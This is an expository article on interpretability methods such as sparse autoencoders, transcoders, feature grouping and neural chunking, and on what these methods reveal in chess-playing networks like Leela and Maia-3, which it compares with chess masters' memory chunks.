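Training adjusts both sets of weights by gradient descent so that $\hat{x}$ comes close to $x$. Some versions have no fixed $K$ and discourage activity with a penalty instead. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give a general form of the loss:

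$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z)$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty that grows with the amount of activity in $z$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Every decoder direction has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by pairing tiny activations with very long directions.

In a made-up example with three neurons, four features and $K = 2$, the layer's activity is $(3, 0.2, 2)$ and all the constants are zero. The encoder measures how far the activity extends along each feature's direction.

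| Feature | Direction | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: castled king | (1, 0, 0) | 3.00 | 3 |
| 2: pawn chain | (0, 1, 0) | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3: pin | (0, 0, 1) | 2.00 | 2 |
| 4: castled king with pawn chain | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.96 | 0 |

Feature 4 scores high only because its direction overlaps with feature 1's, and TopK removes it. The decoder adds three units of feature 1 to two of feature 3 and gets $(3, 0, 2)$. The squared error is $0.2^2 = 0.04$.

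Now suppose the activity is $(3, 4, 0)$. The dictionary can express it exactly as three units of feature 1 plus four of feature 2, or as five units of feature 4. The second uses one feature instead of two and less total activity (5 instead of 7), so a sparsity rule favours it. If castled kings and pawn chains usually appeared together in these proportions, training would tend to give the combination its own feature. This somewhat resembles chunking, where parts that keep occurring together become one unit.

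According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. A single feature in the dictionary may therefore stand for two things that the network represents separately.

Real dictionaries are much larger. For one layer of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders with 8 or 16 times as many features as the layer has numbers, and allowed between 64 and 256 features to be active at once. The training text ran to 500 million tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

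### How a feature gets its label

Training produces directions without names, so researchers name a feature by running many inputs through the network, picking out those that activate it most, and looking for what they have in common. Lin and colleagues did this with squares on chessboards, but most of this work uses text.

A language model can now label units and test the labels. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o-mini describe the passages that most activated a unit. The model was then given 20 new passages, ten of which activated the unit, and had to identify those ten from the description alone. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

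They applied this test to individual neurons. Accuracy was 61% for an ordinary small language model and 87% for one they had designed so that only eight neurons per layer could be active at a time. One neuron in the second model responded to text about loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story.

Labeling a feature by the examples that activate it most strongly can mislead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a feature that is active on the name Michael Jordan but even more active on the word "synergy". A unit may also be active because of text much earlier in the passage. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled neurons from every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the eight preceding tokens explained their activity well only in the first three layers.

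Some features are easier to name by their effects. Ameisen and colleagues use labels such as "say a sport" for features that make particular next words more likely.

### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes the activity at one point in a network, while a transcoder imitates a step of the network's calculation. The step is usually an MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of a layer that processes each token separately in a transformer, the design behind most language models. If $x$ goes into the MLP and $y$ comes out, the transcoder computes

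$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

and training reduces the difference between $\hat{y}$ and $y$. The formula is almost the same as before, but the autoencoder receives the list it has to reproduce, while the transcoder has to predict the MLP's output from its input. Each transcoder feature therefore links a pattern that the MLP responds to with a contribution to what the MLP does next.

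Researchers can rarely check whether either method finds the right units, because the right units are usually unknown. Korznikov and colleagues built their unusual model to make this check possible. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, and each MLP's output is the sum of the contributions from its eight active neurons, so the correct directions are known in advance. They trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on one of these MLPs, with the right dictionary size and $K$, and then looked for the closest match to each true direction.

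The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The transcoder's output directions averaged 0.71 and the autoencoder's 0.47. An average of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, well short of a perfect match, but 8,192 random directions in this space would score only about 0.23.

The test also somewhat favours the transcoder, because the MLP uses the same TopK calculation. Still, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that in ordinary language models, transcoder features generally get higher interpretability scores than autoencoder features at the same reconstruction error.

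Ameisen and colleagues extended the idea with a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features respond to activity in one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest, built for Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features. In a smaller, 18-layer model, they replaced all the MLPs with transcoder features. The altered model chose the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases, which excluded those where the original was very confident. The test is demanding because small errors build up from layer to layer, but the result also shows how much of the calculation the features miss.

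### Groups that come from co-activation

A dictionary lists features one at a time. If a chess formation corresponds to several features, researchers need to find out which ones belong together. The most direct way is to check which features are active on the same inputs.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes a simple way to group features in a network that drives a car. The procedure starts with 384 features and 106,360 road scenes, and drops features active in fewer than 0.5% or more than 50% of the scenes. It then links any two of the remaining 258 features whose activity correlates above a chosen threshold. A group is any set of three or more features that these links connect, directly or through other features. Two features can therefore be in the same group without being active together, if each is often active alongside a third.

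*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses a different measure of association. It treats each feature as either on or off and calculates the *mutual information* of every pair, which is how much knowing the state of one feature helps to predict the state of the other:

$$I = H_g + H_h - H_{gh}$$

Here $H_g$ and $H_h$ measure how unpredictable features $g$ and $h$ are on their own, and $H_{gh}$ measures how unpredictable the pair is. Dividing by $\sqrt{H_g H_h}$ gives a number between 0 and 1, which is 0 for two unrelated features and 1 for two that always switch on together.

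The procedure keeps the top 1% of pairs and searches for communities, which are sets of features with many links among themselves and few to the rest. It found 814 communities of at least four features. A community resembles a chunk as Gobet and colleagues define it, but its elements are features, and each may already stand for a whole formation or for something that has no parts.

Mutual information is also high for two features that are never on together, if one is on exactly when the other is off. Bhalla and colleagues show why such pairs can belong in one group. In Llama, days of the week lie along a loop in the space of activations, and an autoencoder covers the loop with several features, each for one stretch. A feature for Monday and one for Thursday are rarely active together, although both belong to the same concept. Years also split across features, some of which respond to the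 decade and others to the last digit.

To find such groups, Bhalla and colleagues borrowed the Ising model from physics. They set $s_i$ to 1 if feature $i$ is active and to −1 if it is not, and fitted

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each feature is active, so $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two features, excluding indirect links through other features. A positive $J_{ij}$ means the two tend to be active together, and a negative one means they tend to exclude each other. Either kind of link can indicate a group.

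### Groups that come from geometry

One could also group features with similar decoder directions, without looking at when they are active. Bhalla and colleagues compared this with four other measures, using three features each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising links and a simpler measure of how often one feature is active when another is separated the three groups most clearly. Similarity of direction failed to recover the groups, as did the ordinary correlation between activation strengths, so measures based on activity can also fail.

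Nine features make a small test, but there is good reason to expect the geometric method to miss related features. An autoencoder describes a flat surface most efficiently with two directions that differ as much as possible, so two features can work closely together while pointing at right angles to each other. In the made-up example, the method would classify the castled king and the pawn chain as unrelated however often they appeared together.

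### Groups that researchers make by hand

Researchers use their own judgement to group features in many published diagrams. An *attribution graph* shows how active features contributed to one particular output. Its points are tokens, features and possible outputs, and each arrow shows how strongly one point raised or lowered another. Even after researchers remove the weakest parts, a graph can have hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows, so they merge features with similar roles into *supernodes* to make it readable.

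Ameisen and colleagues had a model complete the abbreviation of a fictional organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, after the letter N. Three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts and styles of capitalisation. Because only the word's first letter mattered for this task, and all three features increased the activation of the same later features, the researchers merged them into one "supernode". To check the resulting diagram, they reversed the activations of a supernode, and later supernodes largely weakened as expected from the diagram's arrows.

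They also tried grouping features automatically, by direction and by the pattern of arrows, but neither method produced all the groupings they wanted. Later projects have automated more of the work. For example, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by how they respond to a set of related test prompts.

*ADAG* compares units by how much each word of the prompt contributed to their activity and by how much they raised or lowered the score of each possible next word. It calculates a similarity for each measure and combines the two with a harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. This keeps apart units that respond to the same words but have opposite effects.

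In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a language model the features' descriptions and asked it to group them. A person may need one to two hours to annotate a graph, while this method cost between a few cents and about 60 cents. They tested it on 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the model being studied is thought to retrieve Texas before Austin. The method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of them. Suppressing the group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its activity made it more likely.

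They also compared the automatic method's groups with human ones on 15 graphs. Given a description of a group, a language model picked its one member out of ten features 67% of the time for human groups and 81% for automatic groups of similar size. This test favours the automatic method, because it checks whether the features' descriptions fit together, and the method formed its groups from those same descriptions. When the language model instead had to recognise texts that activate a group, both kinds of group scored about 82%.

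Supernodes help explain one output, but they are a poor match for a chess player's chunks. The three "Digital" features belong together because the task was to write an abbreviation, and a researcher might reasonably separate them on another prompt. A chunk in long-term memory persists from one position to the next. Groups based on co-activation across a large dataset are more like chunks, since they don't depend on any single input.

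### Wu and colleagues' method

Unlike these methods, the approach in *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) started from research on human memory. The paper cites Chase and Simon's work on chess. Wu and colleagues developed the approach further in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*.

Wu and colleagues' basic assumption, which they call the *reflection hypothesis*, is that a well-trained network's activity mirrors the regularities in its training data. They define a population chunk as a ball whose centre is the average activity of a certain subset of neurons, and whose radius is how far the activity may stray and still count as the same chunk. Neurons outside the subset can have any level of activity. They propose three ways to find such patterns, for different kinds of data.

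**Discrete sequence chunking** is for small networks. It sorts each neuron's activations into a few clusters and replaces each activation with the number of its nearest cluster. The state of a three-neuron network might become 021, and the next state 110. The network's activity over time becomes a sequence of these strings, and the method repeatedly merges strings that often follow one another, much as Wu's model of human learning merges A and B into AB.

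**Population averaging** is for large networks, and requires a researcher to mark where something appears in the input. Suppose a word $s$ appears at positions $V(s)$ in a text, and $h_{i,j}$ is the activity of neuron $i$ at position $j$. The method first averages each neuron's activity over those positions to get $\bar{h}_i$. It then keeps the neurons that never stray from their average by more than a set tolerance:

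$$C(s) = \{\, i : |h_{i,j} - \bar{h}_i| \le \text{tol} \ \text{ for all } j \in V(s) \,\}$$

The radius $\Delta$ is the largest deviation among the marked examples, as a squared distance divided by the total number of neurons $d$:

$$\Delta = \max_{j \in V(s)} \frac{\lVert h_{C(s),j} - \bar{h}_{C(s)} \rVert^2}{d}$$

A new activation belongs to the chunk if its deviation is no larger than $\Delta$. The table shows a made-up example with four neurons and three appearances of the word "cheese".

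| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First appearance | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second appearance | 1.1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Third appearance | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

With a tolerance of 0.2, only neurons 1 and 3 qualify, and $\Delta$ is $0.1^2/4 = 0.0025$. If those neurons later take the values 1.05 and −0.55, the deviation is 0.00125, which is below $\Delta$, so the method outputs "cheese". If they take the values 0.7 and −0.5, the deviation is 0.0225, which is above $\Delta$, so the method does not output "cheese".

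A neuron is included in a chunk if its value stays steady when the word appears, even if it has the same value for every other word. To deal with this, Wu and colleagues try 40 tolerances, from 2 down to about 0.0003, and keep the one that best separates the marked positions from the others. This makes the chunk as a whole distinctive, but some of its neurons may still contribute nothing to the separation.

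**Unsupervised chunk discovery** needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of $K$ directions $D_k$ by making each of $M$ activations $X_m$ as similar as possible to its closest entry:

$$L = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ \max_{k}\ \cos(D_k, X_m)$$

Wu and colleagues used 2,000 entries. The loss depends only on the best match for each activation and ignores all the other entries.

### What they found

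The first experiments used *recurrent networks*, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next. The networks had 12 units and learned to predict the next letter in sequences containing ABCD. In some sequences ABCD repeated, in others it appeared occasionally in a long run of Es, and in the hardest it appeared among random Es, Fs and Gs. The networks' activity showed a recognisable pattern whenever ABCD appeared. After discrete sequence chunking, a look-up table from strings to letters correctly identified every letter in the test sequence.

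This is weaker evidence for chunks than it may seem. Each letter feeds directly into the network's state, so a recurring state for A and another for B would be enough for perfect decoding, even if nothing in the network joined the four letters into a unit. Wu and colleagues' other experiments are more informative because they show that the recurring states affect what the network does. Copying a state from one point in a sequence to another, which they call *grafting*, changed the network's memory and predictions. Grafting also helped a network learn a new vocabulary faster when the new items combined familiar ones.

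Wu and colleagues then applied population averaging to large language models (Llama-3 and three models with different designs, T5, RWKV and Mamba) and found that population chunks could detect words in new text. For "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake", they used only one essay to find the chunks and another to test them. A language model also begins by looking up a fixed list of numbers for each token, so "cheese" starts with the same activity wherever it appears. Detecting the word in early layers is therefore easy and does not show that the model has learned to group anything.

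Wu and colleagues used short stories to test for a more abstract chunk. Some stories followed a fixed outline, or *schema*, in which someone goes to a place that sells food, buys something, goes somewhere to eat it, and reacts. In one, the narrator buys a muffin at a bakery, walks to a park, takes a bite and smiles. Other stories broke the schema, such as one about eating leftovers on the couch. The researchers found the chunk using 20 stories that followed the schema and 13 that did not, then tested it on 18 new stories that followed the schema and 15 that did not.

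Wu and colleagues conclude that population chunks can encode both single words and a story's schema, or outline of events. If so, the result is relevant to chess, because stories with different words can share a schema, much as positions with different pieces can share the idea of a bad bishop. But in their examples, the stories that follow the schema mention buying food and the others do not, so a chunk that responded to buying food would pass the test without representing the order of events. Stories with the same four events in a different order would be a better control.

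The researchers also intervened in Llama. When they asked it "Hello, how are you doing?", it normally introduced itself as a law student. When they grafted the chunk for "cake" by setting its neurons to their average values, Llama talked about the sweetness of cakes instead. Grafting the chunk for "cheese" made it talk about cheese, and the method worked for many other concepts and types of question. *Freezing* a chunk's neurons, so that they could not respond as usual, suppressed the concept.

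These interventions show that the patterns influence the model's output, which detection alone could not show. They are weaker evidence that a population chunk is a natural unit. Forcing neurons into the state they have when the model processes "cheese" is a little like adding the word to the prompt, and it could work just as well if that state were a mixture of many smaller parts.

### Do population chunks beat sparse autoencoders?

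Wu and colleagues say that their chunks identify concepts better than the best features of a sparse autoencoder. They compare a population average with the individual autoencoder features most active for the concept, and they present the result as a graph.

The population average has two advantages here. Researchers use the places where the word appears to build it and tune its tolerance to separate those places from the rest, whereas the autoencoder learned its features without being given the word. The average also combines many neurons, while each feature is tested alone. Suppose an autoencoder has separate features for cheese in recipes, cheese on pizza and cheesemaking, and each kind of passage is equally common. The best single feature would find a third of the passages, although the three together would find all of them. Bhalla and colleagues' results for days and years suggest that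 such splitting is common.

The comparison supports only the claim that a detector that uses labels and combines many neurons can find a word better than a single feature that an autoencoder learned without labels. To show that population chunks are better units, researchers could give the same labels to a detector that combines several autoencoder features, or compare the autoencoder with unsupervised chunk discovery, which also learns without labels.

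### One best match or a sum?

Unsupervised chunk discovery assigns each activation to one dictionary entry, while a sparse autoencoder represents it as a sum of several. In the chess example, chunk discovery matches the activity $(3, 0, 2)$ to the castled king, with a cosine of $3/\sqrt{13} \approx 0.83$, and omits the pin, while the autoencoder identifies both the castled king and the pin.

Wu and colleagues found that the cosine between an activation and its best-matching entry was about 0.5, so one entry accounts for about a quarter of the activation's squared length ($0.5^2 = 0.25$). An equal mixture of four perpendicular directions would have a cosine of exactly 0.5 with each of them. The low cosine could also mean that 2,000 entries are too few, but it suggests that a single match leaves out most of what the network represents at that point.

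Recall by chunks is closer to summing several units than to picking the single best match. Chase and Simon's master rebuilt a position from several groups of pieces, while a program that could report only the best-matching group would put back only a few pieces. Picking a single best match is more like one step in recall, in which a discrimination net sorts one part of the board to one chunk. A single match could describe a whole position only if the player had a template that covered nearly everything on the board.

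The sum is also an imperfect model, because a feature can be active at any strength, while the programs that simulate chess memory either recognise a chunk or don't. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) describes an intermediate design called a *codebook*, which selects the several entries most similar to an activation and treats each as on or off. Of the three designs, this comes closest to how a player recognises a handful of chunks at a glance. But a codebook adds its entries together in one shared space, where they can overlap and partly cancel, while a player who recalls two chunks puts their pieces on separate squares.

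## What have these methods found in networks that play chess?

Many chess networks are transformers that process the 64 squares of the board the way a language model processes words, with a separate list of activations for each square. Researchers can therefore see which squares a feature is active on, which makes it easier to compare features with groups of pieces.

Most of the work described here concerns two families of networks, *Leela Chess Zero* and *Maia-3*. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine whose networks learn from games it plays against itself. The engine normally combines a network with a search through possible continuations, but interpretability researchers study the network alone, which processes the board once and gives every legal move a probability. Maia-3 predicts which move a human player of a given rating would choose.

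### Reading the board and looking ahead

Some of the earlier work used *probes*, small classifiers trained to read one fact from a network's activations, such as which piece stands on e4. In 2024 Adam Karvonen found the current position of the pieces in the activations of a language model that had learned chess only from written lists of moves. Lin and colleagues report that later work also recovered piece locations with sparse autoencoders.

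This was good evidence that a network can work out the state of a game from the moves, but it has little bearing on chunks, because a probe that reads one square at a time will succeed whether the network represents three pawns in front of a king as one unit or as three separate facts. Leela and Maia-3 receive the board directly, so the question for these networks is how they use it.

In 2024, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, reported that one of Leela's networks represents future moves. In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. To find out where the network keeps the information it needs, they used *activation patching*:

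1. They ran the network on the real position and on a slightly altered one in which a different move is best.
2. They copied the activations of a single square, in a single layer, from the altered run into the real one.
3. They measured how much the correct move's probability fell. A large fall means that the square carried information the network needed.

The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 typically had an effect equivalent to cutting a probability from 50% to 13%. A probe could also identify that square from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

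Some of this information travels through *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one square to another. Of the 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues found 22 that link squares a knight's move apart, 27 that link squares a bishop's move apart and 29 that link squares a rook's move apart. Another head often carried information from the landing square of the second move back to the landing square of the first.

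These results don't show how often the network looks ahead, because Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, and they followed only one line of play in each. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to the player's third and fourth moves, although the evidence for the fourth was weak. Cruz also found evidence that the network weighs alternative lines. However, the head that carries information back mattered most when the opponent's reply was a capture on the square the player had just moved to, and much less in other kinds of position, a difference that a general label such as "look-ahead head" would hide.

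### What the features in Leela respond to

Lin and colleagues broke down a whole network rather than individual heads, using a newer and stronger version of Leela called BT4. They trained a transcoder for the MLP in each of its 15 layers and a similar sparse replacement for each attention layer. An attention feature is active on one square because of what stands on others, and the method shows which squares contributed.

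Each layer has 16,384 features of each kind, with 30 of each kind active on any one square. A single position therefore produces 57,600 feature activations (30 features × 64 squares × 15 layers × 2 kinds), whereas a master recalls the same position as a handful of chunks. The same feature can be active on many squares, however.

Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored samples of features and single neurons from 1 to 5. They judged how consistent the squares activating each unit were and how complex a pattern the unit seemed to represent.

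| | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Attention features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Single neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

There were only three raters, but the gap in consistency is wide. Arora and colleagues' case for using single neurons in language models was based on sparseness, and it does not seem to carry over to what chess players can recognise in this network. The modest complexity scores suggest that most features respond to fairly simple things.

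Lin and colleagues also tested some of their labels by turning each into a rule that a program could check. *Precision* is the share of a feature's active squares that fit the rule. *Recall*, in this sense, is the share of rule-fitting squares where the feature is active. The table shows eight of the 21 features they tested.

| What the feature appears to represent | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
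| An enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| One of the player's own pawns | 100% | 100% |
| A square the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A square next to the enemy king where the queen can give check | 83.5% | 33.1% |
| A possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A check that will cost the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
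| A square where the enemy queen threatens immediate checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The labels for single pieces are perfect, but those for tactics are much less accurate. The checkmate feature is active on only a tenth of the squares that fit its description, and a third of its active squares don't fit. When a feature misses many of the squares that fit, Lin and colleagues think the description is often broader than the feature, and other features cover the remaining cases. That is plausible, but they did not show that these other features exist for each tactic.

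The researchers chose these 21 features because they could interpret them, so the table shows how well a label can fit a feature, which may not be typical. None of the 21 stands for a familiar formation such as a pawn chain or a castled king.

### A checkmate the network undervalued

Lin and colleagues used their features to investigate a position in which White can checkmate by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, slightly less than a pawn capture on g7. Such failures are rare. BT4 solved 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles.

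The checkmate works because White's bishop on d3 also attacks h7 and Black's rook on f7 does not defend that square. The network had features for both facts. Three attention features carried information about the bishop from d3 to h7. When Lin and colleagues blocked that connection, the probability of the checkmate fell to 23.4%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%. Another feature marked the squares that the rook defends. Copying its activity onto h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, reduced the probability to 9.3%.

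A white pawn on g2, in front of the king, kept the network from choosing the checkmate, even though the pawn plays no part in it. Taking the pawn off the board made the network choose the checkmate, and so did leaving the pawn there but removing the "own pawn" feature on g2.

| Move | Original position | Pawn taken off g2 | "Own pawn" feature removed on g2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
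| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Lin and colleagues propose that because the pawn protects White's queen on h3, the network treats the position as secure and plays too cautiously. Removing the pawn feature did weaken a later feature for queen exchanges by 37%. But when they suppressed the queen-exchange feature directly, the probability of the checkmate rose by less than 4 percentage points, compared with 62 when they removed the pawn feature. The probability of capturing on d7 also rose, whereas removing the pawn feature had almost eliminated that move. Most of the pawn feature's effect must therefore reach the output by some route other than the queen-exchange feature.

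The experiment also can't show whether the network has a unit for the king's whole pawn shelter. If it has one, removing the feature for a single pawn would disrupt that unit as well.

A related problem is common in the older network that Jenner and colleagues studied. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move that network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The signs of look-ahead were still present, but later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activity in one late layer so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it chose the correct move in 71.7% of these puzzles.

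BT4's uncertainty about the checkmate may have a similar cause, though nobody has shown that the two networks share a mechanism. Either way, a network can contain accurate features for everything that makes a move good and still choose a different move.

### The features in Maia-3

Maia-3 is in some ways a better candidate for having human-like units, because it learned from human games. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that the largest Maia-3 model predicts the exact move a person played 57.1% of the time. They trained a cross-layer transcoder on two of the eight layers in an earlier version, choosing layers that had seemed especially interpretable.

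The transcoder had 8,192 features, and Monroe and colleagues examined the first 20 from each layer. Because the order of the features is arbitrary, this is close to a random sample, unlike Lin and colleagues' selection. Of the 38 features for which they give a description, they marked six as not interpretable. The others include:

- an enemy knight pinned by the player's bishop;
- a square where the player's knight could give check;
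- a square deep in enemy territory that two rooks, or a rook and queen, attack;
- an enemy king in danger of checkmate on its back row;
- a square that suits the player's knight in positions from one particular opening, the Queen's Gambit.

By a rough count, 18 of the 32 described features involve an attack, a threat or control of a square. Only a few come close to representing a castled king. One is active on the player's king when it is on its starting square, or on a neighbouring square if the king has castled. Another is active on an enemy pawn near the corner that helps shelter the enemy king. A third responds to castling on the queen's side or to a standoff between two pawns, which seems an odd combination for a single unit. None of the descriptions mentions a pawn chain.

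Monroe and colleagues call these results preliminary. They described each feature after looking at the positions that activated it most strongly and, unlike Lin and colleagues, did not report precision and recall. A feature can also depend on pieces far from the square where it is active, so a description of that square may leave out part of the pattern.

### The head that seemed to detect forks

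In a series of posts in 2026, Litman showed how easily a convincing label can be wrong. He searched the smallest version of Maia-3, which has five million weights, for the part that detects a knight fork of the king and queen. This fork is powerful because the opponent must answer the check and then loses the queen.

The network gives each move a raw score, called a *logit*, before converting the scores into probabilities. Litman estimated this score at successive stages of the network for 500 forks from human games. In 92% of them, the fork's score first passed a chosen threshold immediately after the attention heads in layer 5. The second-best move did so in only 18% of positions, so layer 5 was not simply where good moves pass the threshold.

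He then removed one head at a time from that layer, a method called ablation. Removing head 5 lowered the fork's logit by an average of 2.78 over 100 positions (an earlier post gives 2.94), while no other head in the layer changed it by more than 0.14. If the other moves' logits stay the same, a fall of 2.78 divides a move's odds by about 16, which would lower a probability of 80% to 20%. The fork stopped being the network's first choice in 62 of the 100 positions.

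The head had a large causal effect and other heads did not, so the label "fork detector" looked well supported. But every fork in the test was also a knight move, and usually a very good one. Litman therefore tried pawn forks, which have the same purpose, and then other kinds of knight move.

| Type of move | Average change in logit when head 5 is removed |
|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | −2.78 |
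| Pawn fork of king and queen | +0.10 |
| Good knight move that creates a real threat | −0.67 |
| Good knight move that attacks nothing new | −0.30 |
| Bad knight move that creates a real threat | +0.27 |
| Bad knight move that attacks nothing new | +0.78 |

A negative number means the head normally supports the move, and a positive number means the head normally counts against it. The head had almost no effect on pawn forks, so it does not detect forks in general. Litman concluded that the head grades knight moves, because it supports good ones, most of all forks, and counts against bad ones, especially those that achieve nothing.

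The new label is better, but it may also need revising. Litman defined a good move as the network's first choice and a bad move as one that the network ranked tenth or lower and gave a probability of 2% or less. Any head with a strong influence on knight moves will tend to support the moves the network ranks highly and count against those it ranks low, because the head's own output helps determine the ranking. Using an independent chess engine to judge the moves would be a stronger test. Litman also tested only one version of the network, at a high skill setting.

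Researchers can also misidentify what a feature responds to if they examine only the positions that activate it most. If these all contain a knight fork, the feature might respond to forks, to knight checks or to strong knight moves. To find out which, researchers need positions that separate these possibilities, much as Gobet and Simon used mirror images to separate the relations between pieces from their location.

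### Does the network treat a fork as a unit?

The closest equivalent of a chunk in a network would be a response to a whole configuration that its parts do not predict. Litman's posts include a direct test of this. He altered positions so that the knight's move gave check without attacking the queen, attacked the queen without giving check, or did neither, and compared the scores:

$$I = F - C - Q + N$$

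Here $F$ is the score of the fork, $C$ of the check alone, $Q$ of the queen attack alone, and $N$ of the move that does neither. If the network just adds a bonus for the check to a bonus for the queen attack, $I$ is zero. Litman found that $I$ was close to zero through most of the network and rose to about 1.5 near the end. He concluded that the network mostly assembles the fork's score from its parts.

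*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, a later paper by the same researcher, gives a result that points the other way. Maia-3 takes a player's rating as an input, so one can ask it to imitate a stronger player without changing any of its weights. Litman raised this setting from 700 to 2500 in a version with 23 million weights and removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn at every step. He then calculated the average depth of the heads that affected a move:

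$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the total size of the changes in the move's logit from removing heads in layer $\ell$. If the total is 2 in layer 2 and 1 in layer 5, the depth is $(4+5)/3 = 3$. If the total in layer 5 then doubles, the depth becomes $(4+10)/4 = 3.5$, even though layer 2 contributes as much as before.

Forks roughly followed this pattern. A head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every skill setting, while two heads in layers 5 and 7 contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at the highest setting as at the lowest. The average depth increased at each of the 18 steps for forks by pawns, knights, bishops and rooks. It also increased for quiet moves and blunders, so part of the shift is not specific to forks.

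The table shows how many layers deeper the calculation moved for forks and for the same moves after Litman had altered the position. (For pawns, the fork and the check alone shifted by about the same amount.)

| Piece that moves | Fork | Check alone | Queen attack alone | Sum of the two parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | +0.86 | +0.40 | +0.34 | +0.74 |
| Bishop | +0.53 | +0.28 | +0.18 | +0.47 |
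| Rook | +0.52 | +0.34 | +0.29 | +0.63 |

The shift for knight forks is larger than the shifts for the two parts combined. If the network only handled the check and the queen attack separately, we would not expect combining them to change where the calculation takes place. The result therefore fits the idea that deeper heads respond to the fork as a whole. Litman presents it as consistent with that idea, not as proof.

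One reason for caution is that rook forks shift by less than the sum of their parts. A more important one is that the sum is not a natural standard for an average depth. If a fork used the heads for a check and the heads for a queen attack side by side, its average depth would lie between the other two, so its shift would normally be about 0.34 to 0.40 for a knight. By that standard, forks by all three pieces in the table shift more than expected. But this could happen without a unit for the fork, because the average can also shift by more than either part if the balance between the two sets of heads changes with the skill setting.

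The rules of chess provide another explanation. A check alone may win nothing, and a queen under attack can usually move away, but the two together win the queen. A fork is therefore worth more than the two threats separately, and any network that judges moves well has to reflect this somewhere. It could do so by working out the opponent's replies, without having stored forks as a familiar pattern. To tell whether a network has stored the pattern, researchers would need to find a feature that is active for forks and much less active for either threat alone, and then show that removing it affects forks in particular. Litman suggests using transcoders for this.

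The skill setting also differs from skill in a human player. In CHREST, stronger play comes from a larger store of chunks. Maia-3 has the same weights at 700 as at 2500, so whatever units it has learned are present at both settings, and the setting can change only how much it uses them.

### How the features compare with a master's chunks

None of these studies directly compares a network's features with the pawn chains and castled-king positions from the recall experiments, so the comparison has to rely on published descriptions. These suggest that features and chunks divide up the board differently.

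Chase and Simon's master mostly grouped neighbouring pieces of the same colour, and seldom put an attacking piece and a distant target in the same chunk. The features in Leela and Maia-3 often concern that relation, such as a bishop pinning a knight or an enemy rook defending a square from across the board. In this respect they are closer to the threats that Linhares and his colleagues thought experts remember than to the chunks that Chase and Simon measured.

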